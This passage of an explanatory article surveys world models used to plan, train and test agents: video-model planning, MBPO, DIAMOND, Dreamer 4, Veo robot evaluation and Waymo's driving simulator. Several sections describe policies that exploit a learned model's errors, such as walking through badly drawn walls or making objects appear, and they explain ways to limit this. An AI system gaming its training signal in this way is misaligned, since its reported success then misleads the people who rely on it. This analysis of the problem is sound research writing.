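The paper gives the same success rates for Wan, 58.26% before tuning and 62.61% after, although tuning made the pictures less attractive. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better control over the model's movements. An untuned model receives its moves as text, and some models that were told only to go forward generated other movements, which can mislead the agent.

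The gap for Wan is 24 trials out of 551, so chance could account for a fair part of it, but all six models that the researchers tuned improved. Better control could explain this, but the tuned models also worked with a panorama instead of a single forward view. When Zhang and colleagues tuned SVD on forward views alone, it reached just 57.9%, so nearly all of its gain came with the panorama. Wan still reached 62.3% with forward-view tuning. Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes text prompts and had no tuning, scored highest at 64.8%.

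Success with the tuned SVD also rose from 53.4% to 61.0% as the average number of simulated futures per trial increased from 3 to 11. In a navigation task where the agent had to find the spot shown in a photograph, the tuned Wan raised success from 35.4% to 45.1%.

Robot-arm tasks were harder, and the best video model raised the vision-language agent's success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. When a diffusion policy proposed the plans instead, success rose from 24.0% to 44.7%. But they had withheld the written instruction from that policy to make its proposals more varied, so part of the gain may come from selecting plans that match the task.

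The tuned models generate clips of 13 to 17 frames. Each new round starts from a real observation, so errors have little time to build up. This suits one-shot models, although the study doesn't compare them directly with rollout models.

### How a search exploits a model's mistakes

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value favours plans that the model has overestimated. Suppose every plan is worth 10 points, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest estimate will be 11.7 points among two plans, 13.5 among five, and about 19.7 among 1,000.

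An agent that compares two to five plans is therefore fairly safe. Reinforcement learning searches much harder, because it repeatedly adjusts the policy towards whatever the model rewards. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and a policy trained in a video model could learn to walk through a wall that the model draws badly. Compounding errors make this worse, because a long rollout takes the policy into situations where the model is least reliable.

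Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how long a rollout should be. They put a limit on how far a policy's real total reward can fall short of the prediction. Leaving out the terms for how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, the limits are

$$\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad\text{for full rollouts}, \qquad \frac{2\,k\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{for rollouts of } k \text{ steps from real states}.$$

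Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error per step. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit for full rollouts is 198. No policy can earn more than 100, so this guarantee is useless. The limit is 2 for a one-step rollout and 30 for a 15-step rollout.

Taken literally, one version of their theory implies that the model shouldn't be used at all, because it assumes worst-case model error when the policy changes. The researchers measured this error and found that it was smaller for models trained on more data, which justified short rollouts.

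The MBPO algorithm starts many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited. It trains several networks and picks one at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on any single network's mistakes. A learned value estimate accounts for rewards after the rollout ends. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what SAC, a strong method that doesn't use a world model, achieved in 3 million.

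On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well even though the model was still fairly accurate, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor to learn from. A check for whether the trained policy exploited the model's errors compared its reward in the model with its reward in the real task. The two were closely related, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the reward.

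### Training a policy entirely inside the model

Two newer systems train the policy entirely inside the world model. In DIAMOND, the Atari model from *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), a separate network predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. The agent plays the real game, the world model trains on everything recorded so far, the agent trains inside the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

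This loop makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors. If the agent discovers a trick that works only in the model, it will try the trick in the real game, and the model is then trained on footage of what really happens.

DIAMOND works with pixels because discrete tokens can lose small but important details, such as a distant traffic light. In Breakout, where the player has to follow a small ball, DIAMOND scored 132.5, compared with 83.7 for the best earlier agent trained inside a world model.

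The benchmark, Atari 100k, allows about two hours of real play in each of 26 games. It scores an agent as

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}},$$

so that 1 equals a human player. DIAMOND averaged 1.46, a record at the time for agents trained entirely within a world model. A few games push this average up. It scored 7.2 in Boxing but under 0.01 in Bank Heist, and the average over the middle half of the results is 0.64. The best methods on the benchmark didn't train this way.

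Dreamer 4 doesn't practise in the real game at all. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings, because live practice would be unsafe for a half-trained robot in the real world. The training data are 2,500 hours of human play with key presses and mouse movements, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

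The world model generates latent frames one at a time, using four network passes for each. It combines Diffusion Forcing with training that lets the network take large denoising steps. Hafner and colleagues also made the network predict the clean frame directly, because predicting the direction between noise and picture, as many video models do, produced subtle errors that accumulated in long rollouts. During generation, they add a little noise to past frames.

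Training the agent has three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded games.
2. The same network gains extra outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for a given task.
3. The policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, while the world model itself stays fixed.

Stage 2 avoids the luck problem by withholding the task from the part of the network that predicts frames, so only actions can influence what happens next. If the predictor had access to the goal "find a diamond", it could learn to make diamonds appear, because players with that goal often found them.

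Stage 3 includes no real games that could reveal when a strategy works only in the world model, so Hafner and colleagues penalize the policy for moving too far from the human players' behaviour. The policy update also uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, which should limit the influence of an absurdly high imagined reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without playing the real game during training. It used one hundredth as much data as VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent. Like MBPO, it starts its rollouts from recorded situations and uses a value estimate for what comes later, so it never has to simulate the whole task at once. Obtaining a diamond shows that the policy can complete the sequence, but doesn't show how reliably it does so. Hafner and colleagues list a short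 memory and an imprecise inventory among the world model's weaknesses, and either could cause a policy to make mistakes in a task that depends on collecting items.

### Testing robots in generated video

Testing policies with a world model is easier than training them with one, because the model only has to predict which policies will do well. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, concludes that ranking policies correctly and supporting reliable decisions are more informative measures of a world model than pixel accuracy.

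The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model receives the current picture and a list of future robot poses, and generates the views from all four of the robot's cameras together. The policies they tested control a two-armed robot and choose one second of movement at a time.

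The researchers ran eight versions of the policy in Veo on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. People watched each generated eight-second episode and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately and rose with the real rates, but they were too low.

One measure weights a simulator's ranking errors by the real difference in success rate. If policy A really succeeds 70% of the time and policy B 60%, but the simulator predicts 40% for A and 45% for B, the order is wrong and the penalty is the real difference, 0.10. The measure takes the largest such penalty for each policy, then averages over the policies. It does not penalize the simulator for predicting success rates that are far too low, which is reasonable for choosing between policies but not for deciding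 whether one is good enough to use.

The researchers also edited the opening picture to add toys, change the background or replace the object the robot had to pick up. They then built the same scenes in reality. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distracting toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. The ranking measure was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though both figures cover only a handful of conditions. Policies were harder to rank on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

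Generated scenes also allow tests that would be dangerous in reality. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. Both behaviours recurred when the team repeated the scenes with real props. These examples confirm that the simulator can find real hazards, but do not show how many it misses.

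Some errors were obvious, such as an object that appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects was modeled especially poorly, which may be why predicted success was too low.

The study doesn't measure whether policies exploit such errors, because its policies learned from real demonstrations and never practised in Veo. A policy trained inside the simulator could learn to make a missing object appear. Repeated testing creates a milder form of the problem. If a team tests 1,000 versions of a policy in Veo and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. Real trials of the chosen version would reveal this.

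### Testing cars on roads that don't exist

Waymo (2026) uses a similar approach for its self-driving cars. SMART simulates only the positions of road users, whereas the Waymo World Model generates what the car's cameras and laser scanners would record. It builds on Genie 3 and runs in real time. One simulation begins with a real event in which a vehicle drives the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the Waymo car evades it.

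The model can also create scenes that cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Genie 3's broad training gives the model knowledge of such scenes that driving footage lacks.

These rare scenes are the most valuable to simulate and the hardest to check against reality. DeepMind could build its edited tabletop scenes with real toys and count the robot's successes, but nobody can stage hundreds of encounters with tornadoes. A simulated crash is still useful because engineers can examine what the car did wrong. Driving safely through a simulated flood is weaker evidence of how the car would perform, because the generated water may be shallower or less slippery than in a real flood.
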